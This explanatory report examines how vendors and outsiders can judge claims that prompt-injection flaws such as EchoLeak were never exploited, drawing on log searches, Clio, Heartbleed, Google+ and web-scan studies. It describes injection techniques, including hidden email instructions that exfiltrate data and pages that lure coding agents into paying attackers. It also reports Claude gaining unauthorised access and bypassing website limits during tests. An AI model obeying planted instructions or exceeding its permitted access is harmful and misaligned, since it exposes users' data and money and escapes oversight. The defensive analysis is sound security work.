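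A pattern search looks for the form of an attack, whatever its exact wording. For EchoLeak, investigators could search for responses containing an image whose address points outside the company and ends in a long string of letters and digits. This would catch attackers who used other websites. It would also match harmless responses that quote marketing emails, which often have long tracking codes in their image addresses.

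Investigators can also search by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The vendor can rank stored passages by how close they are to the researcher's email, so a reworded or translated version may rank highly even if it shares no words with the original. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic used this technique to find abuse of its chatbot, Claude. Several attempts used formats that would have evaded simple string matching, but the software grouped them together. The technique works less well when a short instruction is buried in a long email about a lease, because the instruction may barely change the numbers for the whole email. Investigators would have to compare individual passages, which takes more computing.

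A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case by whether it contains instructions aimed at an AI. It can recognise attacks that look nothing like the researcher's example, and a vendor can run a new classifier on old records. However, it is hard to know how much a classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues compared the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers with another model's classifications. The safety classifiers had flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31 percent in a group of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. They also often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. Some conversations in these groups may have been acceptable, and none of these examples concerned prompt injection. Still, a vendor that had measured its classifier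 only on the first group would have badly overestimated how well it worked on the second.

All these searches examine what the model read or wrote. The vendor can also search the requests its servers sent out, regardless of how the attack was worded. Investigators might list every address the assistant opened during the exposure window, then remove those the user had mentioned and those that thousands of other customers' assistants also opened. If one assistant contacted an obscure site once, with a long code at the end of the address, someone should look at that conversation. An attacker can evade this search by collecting the data through a popular service, such as a shared spreadsheet.

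Reviewers then have to decide which results are attacks. A security consultant may have asked the assistant to explain a malicious email, or a hobbyist may have tried the flaw on a personal account. Reviewers must read the surrounding conversation to tell these cases from attacks, so a broader search means the vendor's staff will read more private messages from innocent users.

### A million false alarms

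Successful attacks are rare, so even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor has a billion stored conversations, of which 1,000 contain a successful attack. Its classifier recognises 70 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. It would flag 700 attacks and about a million harmless conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 1,400 conversations for each attack they found. At one minute per conversation, reviewing everything flagged would take one person about eight years, working full-time.

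The vendor could flag fewer harmless conversations by requiring two signs of an attack, such as suspicious text and an unusual outgoing request. If each sign appears in 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, and the two are unrelated, only about 1,000 in a billion harmless conversations will have both. But requiring both signs also misses more real attacks. If each test independently catches 70 percent of them, the pair catches about half.

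A vendor can therefore get an empty result from almost any search by making it strict enough. Readers can judge a no-exploitation claim better if the vendor states how many conversations the search flagged, how many of them human reviewers checked, and on what grounds the reviewers dismissed them.

### Can the search find a known attack?

The finder's own tests are usually the easiest positive control to obtain. If a search misses them, the vendor may have deleted the records, failed to log part of the product, or written a faulty query. The vendor needs to find out which before making any claim.

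Finding the tests proves much less than missing them does, because it shows only that the search catches that version of the attack. For example, a query for the finder's own web address will always return the finder's emails and no one else's.

A vendor can better estimate what share of attacks the search recognises by asking people who do not know how it works to write new versions of the attack, in other languages and with other ways of sending out data. The vendor then adds these to a copy of the records and runs the search. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. If the search finds 15 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share it recognises runs from about 51 to 91 percent. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

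Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that passed such a check, and an earlier one with a fault that no such check would have revealed. The company was looking for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. These cases involved misbehaviour by a model rather than an outside attacker, but the task of finding a few serious cases in a large archive was the same. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search, which relied on AI agents, had missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

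Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed all of them, which would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at a minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

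The four incidents were a small positive control. All of them came from tests built by the same partner company, so an incident in a very different setting might have been harder to recognise. The first scan could have passed a similar check even though it left out some transcripts, because it would have found a known incident placed among the 141,000 it covered.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed further cases a month later, in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. These cases do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's September result, because they may have been less severe or outside the transcripts it searched. OpenAI also disclosed two incidents in October that it rated as critical. It had discovered them only months after they happened,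 according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). During those months, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it was not aware of them.

### Searching conversations that nobody reads

Since reviewers may see private messages, vendors have looked for ways to study conversations without having people read them. The best-documented early system is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and short description for each group. Analysts see only these descriptions, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

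Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, which a large vendor could afford after discovering a serious flaw.

The privacy rules also make this version of Clio almost useless for finding a single attack. One malicious email would probably land in a group of its own, which Clio discards, or in a large group about office leases, whose description would not mention it. The search could miss the finder's tests in the same way if they came from only a few accounts, so it could fail a positive control even when working as designed.

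For safety investigations, Anthropic removes Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, allows staff to trace results to individual accounts, and lets only a small number of authorised people see them. Used this way, Clio helped uncover a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. Designated staff reviewed suspicious groups by hand before the company removed anyone. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. It also leaves out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

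Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system with a stricter privacy protection called differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any output. The system adds random noise to the size of each group and skips groups that then appear too small. In the simplest form of the guarantee, one conversation can change the probability of any given report by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the designers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. The system would then be almost equally likely to produce a clean report whether the records contained one exploitation or none, so a clean report would barely help rule out a single exploitation.

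Anthropic has since renamed its system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research teams each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only totals and descriptions. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals.

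The method could lead a security investigation to find attacks that never happened or to miss ones that did. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none. An investigator who asked "What attack does this conversation contain?" without allowing the answer "none" would get a meaningless count. The pilot also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it would have missed attacks on most office assistants. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which would make rare events even harder to find.

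Another risk is that the models in these systems read text that an attacker may have written. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. They showed that an outsider could add conversations that made the summaries reveal details of someone else's, and they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic's pilot included a privacy audit by a team at Imperial College London, which could not identify any users. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not adequately rule out their attack, since outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance.

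Their experiment was about privacy, but the same weakness could affect a search for old attacks. If planted text can change a model's summary, an injection in a stored email might lead a reviewing model to mark the email as harmless. A vendor that uses a model to look for prompt injections should therefore include injections aimed at that model among its positive controls.

### Calculating what an empty search is worth

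A vendor that has estimated how well its search works can calculate how much an empty result proves. The detection probability for one exploitation, *d*, is the product of three numbers:

*d* = (share of the exposure window still on record) × (share of traffic logged) × (chance that the search recognises a recorded attack)

The last number has to include human error. If the software flags 80 percent of recorded attacks and reviewers correctly identify seven in eight of those, the search as a whole finds 70 percent.

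The figures in the following example are invented. A flaw was open for 120 days, and the vendor still has records for the last 30. It logs 80 percent of its traffic, because the remaining customers have zero data retention, and its search recognises 70 percent of recorded attacks. Then

*d* = 30/120 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.14

If someone exploited the flaw once, the vendor would have an 86 percent chance of finding nothing. If there were *N* independent exploitations, the chance of finding none of them would be (1 − *d*)^*N*, where *d* is the chance of finding any given one. For ten exploitations this is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 percent. The vendor would need 20 exploitations to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

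By the same formula, this vendor would have gained more from keeping records longer than from searching them better. A perfect search would have raised *d* only from 0.14 to 0.20, while keeping records for all 120 days would have raised it to 0.56 with the search it already had.

The calculation assumes that attacks were equally likely on every day of the exposure window. If attackers discovered the flaw only in the final month, the surviving records would cover all their activity and *d* would again be 0.56. If they stopped before that month, *d* would be zero. A vendor often cannot know which case is closer to the truth.

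Customers usually want to know something slightly different, which is how likely it is that attacks took place, given that the search found none. The answer depends partly on how likely attacks seemed before the search, a probability called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that ten independent exploitations had taken place and a 90 percent chance that there had been none. After an empty search, the probability of the ten exploitations is

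(0.10 × 0.22) / (0.10 × 0.22 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.024

The 1 is the chance of finding nothing when there was nothing to find, assuming that reviewers correctly dismiss every false alarm. The search is useful evidence here because it lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent. But if the 10 percent were the chance of a single exploitation, the result would be (0.10 × 0.86) / (0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90), or about 8.7 percent, so a company worried about one targeted theft of its secrets would learn very little from this search.

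People who agree about the quality of a search can still disagree about the conclusion. Someone who started with a 50 percent prior for the ten exploitations would end at about 18 percent. A vendor should therefore publish its estimate of *d*, or the numbers needed to calculate it, and let readers apply their own prior.

### One attacker with one method

The expression (1 − *d*)^*N* treats attacks as independent, as if each used a new method on a random day. But an attacker who finds an email that works will probably send it again.

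Suppose one attacker used the same wording for all ten attacks in the example. The search can then recognise either all of them or none, with a 30 percent chance of none. Even if it can recognise the wording, each attack has only a 20 percent chance of being on record (0.25 × 0.8), so all ten might be missing. The chance of finding nothing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 38 percent, compared with 22 percent if the attacks were independent.

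The search is more likely to miss the attack if the attacker also sent all ten emails on the same day. There is then a 75 percent chance that the vendor has deleted that day's records, and the search will find nothing about 83 percent of the time.

| Illustrative case | Chance that the search finds nothing | Probability of exploitation after an empty search, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated attacks | 22% | 2.4% |
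| Ten attacks with one method, on scattered days | 38% | 4.0% |
| Ten attacks with one method, on one day | 83% | 8.4% |
| One attack | 86% | 8.7% |

Ten closely related attacks are therefore almost as hard to detect as one. Having more victims does not necessarily make detection easier. The chance of missing all of 100 unrelated attacks would be about 3 in 10 million, but if one attacker used the same method for all 100, the chance would be at least 30 percent. A vendor that argues it would surely have noticed a large campaign is assuming that the attacks differed enough for the search to catch at least some of them.

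### Searching a random sample

If a thorough search of every record costs too much, a vendor might search a random sample. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret an empty result. If none of *n* randomly chosen items has some property, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3/*n* of all items have it. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is the rate at which a sample would be empty only 5 percent of the time. For a large sample, the solution is very close to 3/*n*.

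If a vendor searches a random sample of a million conversations from a billion and finds no exploitation, the true rate could still be 3 in a million, or about 3,000 exploited conversations in the full billion. This limit assumes that the search recognises every attack. If it recognises only 60 percent, the limit rises to 3,000/0.6, or 5,000. For a perfect search of 250,000 conversations, the size of each sample in Anthropic's pilot, the limit would be 12,000.

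The vendor would learn far more by running the same imperfect search on all billion records. If the search recognises 60 percent of attacks, it would miss all of four independent attacks only about 2.6 percent of the time (0.4⁴). An empty result would then be strong evidence against four or more attacks, whereas the sample could not rule out thousands. Sampling works well for estimating how often people use an assistant for something common, such as homework, but it is likely to miss a handful of thefts.

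These limits apply only to conversations that the vendor still has. They also require a random sample, so a vendor cannot use the rule if it checks the million most recent conversations or a million that its software had already flagged.

### The Google+ flaw of 2018

Google+, a social network that Google launched in 2011, let users give outside apps access to their profiles and their friends' public profile information. Because of a bug, the apps could also read details that friends had shared with the user but had not made public, such as email addresses, occupations and ages. Google's *Project Strobe*, the October 2018 announcement that disclosed the bug, states that the company discovered and immediately patched it in March 2018.

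Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it analysed the two weeks before the patch. It concluded that the bug had potentially affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 applications may have used the interface. It found no evidence that any developer knew of the bug or abused the interface, or that anyone misused profile data.

Going by the reported dates, those 14 days of logs covered between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the exposure window. *Google+ Will Shut Down After Security Hole Exposed User Data* (Corbett, 2018), citing the Wall Street Journal, dates the exposure from 2015 to March 2018, without exact days. The longest period that fits is 1,185 days, from 1 January 2015 to 31 March 2018, and the shortest is 791 days, from 31 December 2015 to 1 March 2018. Shareholders who later sued the company put the share at "less than 2%", according to the appeals court's opinion,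 *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ikuta, 2021).

Even if Google had logged everything during those two weeks and could recognise every abuse, *d* would have been between 0.012 and 0.018. If ten independent abuses had happened on random days, the chance of missing all of them would have been 84 to 89 percent. A reader who had put the chance of those ten abuses having happened at 10 percent before the announcement should still have put it at about 8.5 to 9 percent afterwards.

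Google's search was reasonable evidence against sustained abuse, because an app that collected profiles month after month would probably still have been active in March 2018. The search could not have detected an app that copied many profiles in 2016 and then shut down. It is also unclear how Google would have recognised misuse, since request logs can show which data an app received but not what the developer did with it.

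The estimate of 500,000 accounts has a similar weakness. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that it apparently came from a single two-week period and concluded that there was no way to know how many people the bug had affected. Multiplying the estimate by the number of two-week periods would not help, because it would count many of the same accounts more than once.

Google said it kept the records for only a short period because it had "made Google+ with privacy in mind". This is a serious argument, since three years of records showing which apps had read whose profiles would have been sensitive. A Google representative gave the same reason to a Canadian parliamentary committee, but went further than the announcement, saying that Google could not identify a set of affected users "because there were none in the data available to us" (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). A listener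 could easily take this to mean that nobody was affected, whereas Google had said in the announcement that it could not confirm which users were.

Three US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. *Senators Demand FTC Investigation into Google's Privacy Practices and Culture of Concealment* (2018), from Senator Markey's office, reproduces their letter, which argues that Google's denials conflict with its lack of sufficient records to determine whether a breach occurred. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, because Google said only that it had found no evidence. It disclosed the two-week limit in the same announcement, so readers who noticed the limit could give the denial less weight.

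Google's decision not to tell users earlier is harder to defend. Its criteria for notifying them included whether it could accurately identify those affected and whether there was any evidence of misuse, and it decided that the bug met neither. But Google had only two weeks of logs, so the bug was very unlikely to meet either criterion, whatever developers had done since 2015.

The shareholders' complaint also described an internal memo warning that disclosure would probably attract immediate interest from regulators. The State of Rhode Island, which had invested its employees' pension money in Google's parent company, Alphabet, led the lawsuit, arguing that Alphabet had misled investors by leaving the problem out of its financial reports. The Star's *Google to pay $350 million to settle shareholders' data privacy lawsuit* (2024) reports that a judge dismissed the case in 2020 and an appeals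 court revived it in 2021. A federal judge approved the $350 million settlement in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024). A separate consumer case recovered $7.5 million, according to *Settlement of In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* by the shareholders' lawyers, Robbins Geller.

The shareholders' case was about what Alphabet had told investors, so the settlement did not establish whether any developer had misused the data. By the time Google found the bug, it had deleted almost all the logs that might have helped to determine this.

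## What can outsiders find without the vendor's records?

An attack also leaves traces in places the vendor does not control. With Dana's assistant, the malicious email passed through a mail server, the bank details arrived at the attacker's website, and someone at the building firm might later notice missing money. Researchers used such traces to look for attacks that exploited one famous flaw in ordinary software before it was public.

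### The Heartbleed study

OpenSSL is a free software library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. One of its features lets a computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, along with the message's length, and having it send the message back. In versions released from 14 March 2012, the receiving computer did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw became known as Heartbleed. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that it affected 24 to 55 percent of popular sites with encrypted connections before the OpenSSL project disclosed it on 7 April 2014.

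The servers' own logs were of little use for finding attacks. Stevens (2014), in *Heartbleed*, attacked a test server two days after the disclosure and found no entry for the attack in its log. But the attack produces packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. Dark Reading's *Debugging The Myths Of Heartbleed* pointed out that anyone who had stored enough packets could search them for attacks made before the disclosure.

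Durumeric and colleagues had access to stored traffic from three research institutions in California and from a honeypot. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious.

| Source of the traffic | Period searched, up to the disclosure |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | February–March 2012, February–March 2013, 23 January–7 April 2014 |
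| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | February–7 April 2014 |
| International Computer Science Institute | First week of April 2014 |
| Honeypot on Amazon's cloud | November 2013–7 April 2014 |

Researchers extended a network monitoring program to recognise the messages that Heartbleed abused. Many of these messages were encrypted, but each one carried an unencrypted label with its type and size. A server's reply that was larger than the request meant the attack had worked, so the researchers could tell successful attacks from failed attempts without reading anyone's data.

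The program found no attempts before the disclosure. The first came about 21.5 hours afterwards, from a computer at the University of Latvia. By the end of April the researchers had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 computers, and 103 of those attempts had succeeded, against 12 real servers. Many of the attempts came from services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable. The later attempts were in effect a positive control, because they showed that the program could recognise the attack in real traffic.

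Durumeric and colleagues found strong evidence that no attacker who knew of the flaw had scanned widely for vulnerable servers during the periods they searched, but they noted that such scanning could have occurred at other times. The Berkeley laboratory's traffic covered 152 of the 755 days between the flaw's release and its disclosure, or about 20 percent. Including the honeypot raises the total to at most 31 percent.

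The study also could not have detected a careful attack on a single target elsewhere, such as a particular bank, because the attacker would have left no trace on the three institutions' networks. Those networks had about 203,000 internet addresses between them, roughly 1 in 21,000 of all possible IPv4 addresses. An attacker who tried every address would probably have reached a server on one of them, though the Berkeley laboratory blocks many scanners before they get that far.

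### Why the method fails for a hosted model

The researchers did not need records from OpenSSL's developers, because thousands of organisations, not the developers, ran the affected servers, and any of them could store the traffic on its own network. An attack on a hosted assistant, however, happens largely inside one company's systems. In an attack like ShadowLeak, even the stolen data goes straight from the vendor's servers to the attacker's website without crossing the customer's network.

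Stored packets would also reveal much less. A Heartbleed attack had a fixed form that was visible despite the encryption, whereas a prompt injection is ordinary language inside an encrypted connection. A customer's packets might show that Dana used the assistant one afternoon, but not what it read. Some companies decrypt and inspect their employees' web traffic. They could recover Dana's question and the answer, but not the emails that the assistant retrieved on the vendor's side.

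Outsiders also cannot study an old version of a hosted product. Stevens could install a two-year-old copy of OpenSSL, attack it and record the result. But after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers, nobody outside the company could run the January version of Copilot to learn what traces a successful attack would have left.

The last difference is how attackers choose their targets. Someone looking for any server with the Heartbleed flaw could try addresses at random, so a few networks could serve as a rough sample of the internet. Someone who wants the building firm's bank details will email that firm, so monitoring other networks is unlikely to reveal the attack.

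Outsiders can still use parts of the method in some cases. Organisations that run a model on their own servers can store all of its traffic, as the Heartbleed victims could have. A customer that had kept detailed records of its web traffic from early 2025 could search them for signs of EchoLeak, because the attack sent the stolen data out through the employee's browser.

### Google's scan of the public web

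Some attackers plant instructions on public web pages and wait for an AI assistant to read them. Anyone can search for these pages, and Google (2026) published the results of one such search on 23 April.

Google used Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, mostly in English, that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. A simple search for injections returned mainly research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three steps. Software first picked out pages with familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's model Gemini then judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged on the page or looked out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results. Most of what they found fell into six categories:

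- pranks, such as invisible text telling assistants to change their tone
- guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include relevant context
- promotion, in which a business tries to make assistants recommend it over its rivals
- deterrence, including one page that lured AI agents to another page that never finished loading
- data theft, of which there were few cases, and Google's example was a site author's experiment
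- destruction, such as commands to delete every file on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed

Google classed the last two as malicious. When it repeated the scan on several snapshots, it found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

The scan's most relevant result for no-exploitation claims is that Google did not see significant numbers of attacks using the data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

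That is useful evidence about web pages, but attacks using EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, two of the best-known methods from 2025, arrive by email. Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes, so the scan could not have found any use of either. Google notes that the archive also omits most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers. Google had seen injections on social media but left them for a separate study.

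The first filter was another weakness because, as Google acknowledges, it might miss uncommon wording. A web page worded like Aim's EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI, might not have reached Gemini or the human reviewers.

Google also sells products that are at risk. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, names users of Google's office assistant as targets of these attacks. The company therefore has a commercial reason to find that attackers are unsophisticated, although it also predicted that attacks would soon grow in scale and sophistication. The scan covered only what was on the web, which is a bigger limitation. Google's records might show whether Gemini read any of these pages for a user and followed the instructions in them, but its post about the scan does not discuss this.

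Common Crawl is public, so others can check this kind of work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the matches were harmless. Including results from two services that scan internet-connected computers, the paper confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to extract information, nine targeting the system prompt and four targeting other secrets. This fits Google's finding that data theft is rare on the public web.

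Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss injections that were disguised, placed in images, or written in languages other than English. It would also miss any site that shows its instructions only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else, as a careful attacker might. Injections can also disappear, and about a third of those in the visible or hidden page content were gone when the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026.

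### Planted instructions and successful attacks

A planted instruction is only an attempt, so Khodayari and colleagues tested how often such instructions work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found. Small open models followed the injected instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models such as GPT followed them in 5 of 800 trials. The models could only write a summary, so the experiment does not show what an assistant with access to email or payments would have done.

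Security companies have found more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Some of the instructions appeared only after a browser ran the page's code, so a search of the stored page source could miss them. Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case of it fooling an ad checker in real use. It rates attacks by the attacker's goal because defenders have limited ability to see which techniques succeed.

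*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake programming documentation page contained instructions for AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. Zscaler tried the page on its own test agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid, so real losses are plausible. Many cryptocurrencies have public payment records, so outsiders might be able to count payments to the attacker. But the site also tried to cheat human developers, so a payment would not prove that an AI had made it.

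Reports of planted instructions continue to appear. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one from the security company Forcepoint, published in the same week as Google's. These reports are evidence that prompt injection happens outside the laboratory, and they make it more likely that someone has tried to exploit a given flaw, but they do not establish that any particular product was exploited.

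The person who planted an instruction may know whether it worked. On 18 sites, Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections designed to expose AI agents, for example by telling them to contact an outside address. The site's owner can see each agent that obeys. A server that receives stolen data keeps the same kind of record, but outsiders would normally see it only if the police seized the server or the thief published the data.

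### Customers, decoys, victims and criminals

Customers can sometimes establish what a company did from their own records. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer in China who used an AI agent to manage services on Alibaba's cloud. In late 2026, some of the agent's ordinary requests began to return errors that contained instructions to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's operating instructions.

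The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's identity, and the results indicated that the text came from Alibaba's systems. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifier of Alibaba's official tool. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, and the case might have remained in doubt if Alibaba had not confirmed it within days. The company called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts.

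One customer's records were therefore enough to reveal the practice, but not how many other customers' agents had received or obeyed the instructions. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News reports that Alibaba has not said whether it received any from others.

Researchers can also set a trap by connecting an assistant to an invented mailbox and putting a unique web address in one of the emails. If a stranger later visited that address, the researchers would have strong evidence that someone had read the mailbox, although they would still need to rule out a stolen password. In the Heartbleed study, 201 computers attacked the honeypot after the disclosure. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that attackers favoured Amazon's cloud because it held so many servers. Being in a popular location would not help a decoy mailbox attract a thief who chooses victims by name.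 The mailbox also has to exist before the vendor fixes the flaw, so researchers can't set one up afterwards to investigate past attacks.

Victims report what they notice, so they are a better source on missing money than on copied data. In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the user would have seen little or nothing unusual. Even if the building firm learned that a criminal had its bank details, it might blame a careless employee or a stolen laptop rather than the assistant.

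Criminals sometimes advertise their methods before anyone identifies a victim. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for prompt injection, including attacks hidden in calendar invitations. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) adds that some are offered by subscription and that Proofpoint believes attackers are preparing new techniques. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that criminal offers to hire or work with AI specialists have increased since January 2026.

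An advertisement that described a flaw before the vendor announced it would show that someone else had known about it, but not that anyone had used it, since sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Researchers can watch only the forums they can get into, and an attacker with a valuable secret method may prefer not to sell it.

### One finding against a long silence

A single outside observation can refute the claim that a flaw was not exploited if it shows that someone used that flaw during the exposure window and that the attack worked on a real target. For EchoLeak, a customer might find a March 2025 email containing hidden instructions, along with a web log showing that an employee's browser sent confidential text to the attacker's site just after the employee asked Copilot a question. Finding a malicious web page in a scan would not be enough, because the page would not show that an attack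 had worked.

A vendor that had said only that it was not aware of any exploitation might still have been telling the truth, but it could not honestly say so again after the customer reported the evidence.

When outsiders find no exploitation, their failure to find any is stronger evidence if they were likely to notice it, as with a vendor's own search. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that ten independent exploitations had taken place and a 90 percent chance that none had. If outsiders had a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, finding none would lower the probability of exploitation from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. If they had only a 1 percent chance of noticing each one, the probability would fall only to 9.1 percent.

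The first figure might suit an attack that drains bank accounts, and the second an attack that quietly copies emails. Outsiders can rarely estimate the figure confidently for a hosted assistant, because they would need to know how many real attacks had gone unnoticed.

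## How does software security establish whether a flaw was exploited?

Outsiders who find signs of an attack need somewhere to report them, and others need somewhere to look them up. Researchers, vendors and governments have spent decades building both for ordinary software.

Most researchers report flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the two publish at an agreed time, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw while every user is still exposed. If the vendor stalls, the finder may publish anyway after a deadline, often 90 days. Many vendors have a disclosure policy saying where to send reports and what researchers may test, and some pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. These programmes can also give researchers some protection from prosecution (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product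 Features*).

The secrecy protects users, but it also delays the search for past attacks. Until the vendor publishes its advisory, customers and security companies do not know what an attack on the flaw would look like, so they cannot search for one. When the vendor reports no known exploitation in that advisory, very few people have had a chance to look. The vendor may have searched its own records, but it often has none if customers run the software on their own machines.

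### Lists of exploited flaws

The best-known public record of exploitation is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started in November 2021. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, requires federal agencies to fix the listed flaws. CISA adds a flaw when it has "reliable evidence" that an attacker is using it against public or private organisations. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw also needs a CVE number and a clear remedy, such as a patch.

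Risk Based Prioritization, an online guide to deciding which flaws to fix first, reproduces CISA's definition of active exploitation, which requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept do not count. SC Media reports that failed attempts at exploitation do count. CISA gets its evidence from researchers, vendors and other partners, and pays for commercial services that report attacks on honeypots.

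An entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw. CISA told SecurityWeek that all the flaws on the list had been exploited in real attacks. Some entries seem to have no public report of an attack, so readers have to trust CISA about those, though it has no obvious reason to invent attacks.

A flaw's absence from KEV is much harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody attacked the flaw. It could also be missing because it has no CVE number, customers have no remedy to apply, or evidence of an attack never reached CISA. The catalogue does not list flaws that CISA examined and cleared, so a reader cannot tell these cases apart.

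Microsoft's "Exploited" field and the SSVC exploitation value, which CISA set to "none" for EchoLeak, have the same weakness. Microsoft's field also covers only attacks before the update, so a flaw first exploited the next day would still be marked NO.

A fourth number, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score, is a forecast, though people sometimes cite it as a record of attacks. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs the statistical model that produces it. Every day, the model estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of each CVE-numbered flaw in the next 30 days. If the model is accurate, about 2 in 100 flaws with a score of 0.02 will have observed attacks in that period. A low score does not show that a flaw was never exploited, because it doesn't cover past attacks. The model is also trained on attacks recorded by sensors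 on the internet, which cannot detect activity inside a vendor's servers.

| Record | What a positive entry means | What a missing or low entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| KEV | CISA had reliable evidence of attacks | Attacks CISA did not learn of, and flaws with no CVE number or no remedy |
| Microsoft's "Exploited" field | Someone exploited the flaw before the update | Attacks unknown to Microsoft, and attacks after the update |
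| SSVC exploitation value | An analyst had reliable, shared evidence of attacks | Attacks that no available source had described at the time |
| EPSS | A model expects someone to observe attacks within 30 days | Whether attacks have already happened |

### CitrixBleed 2

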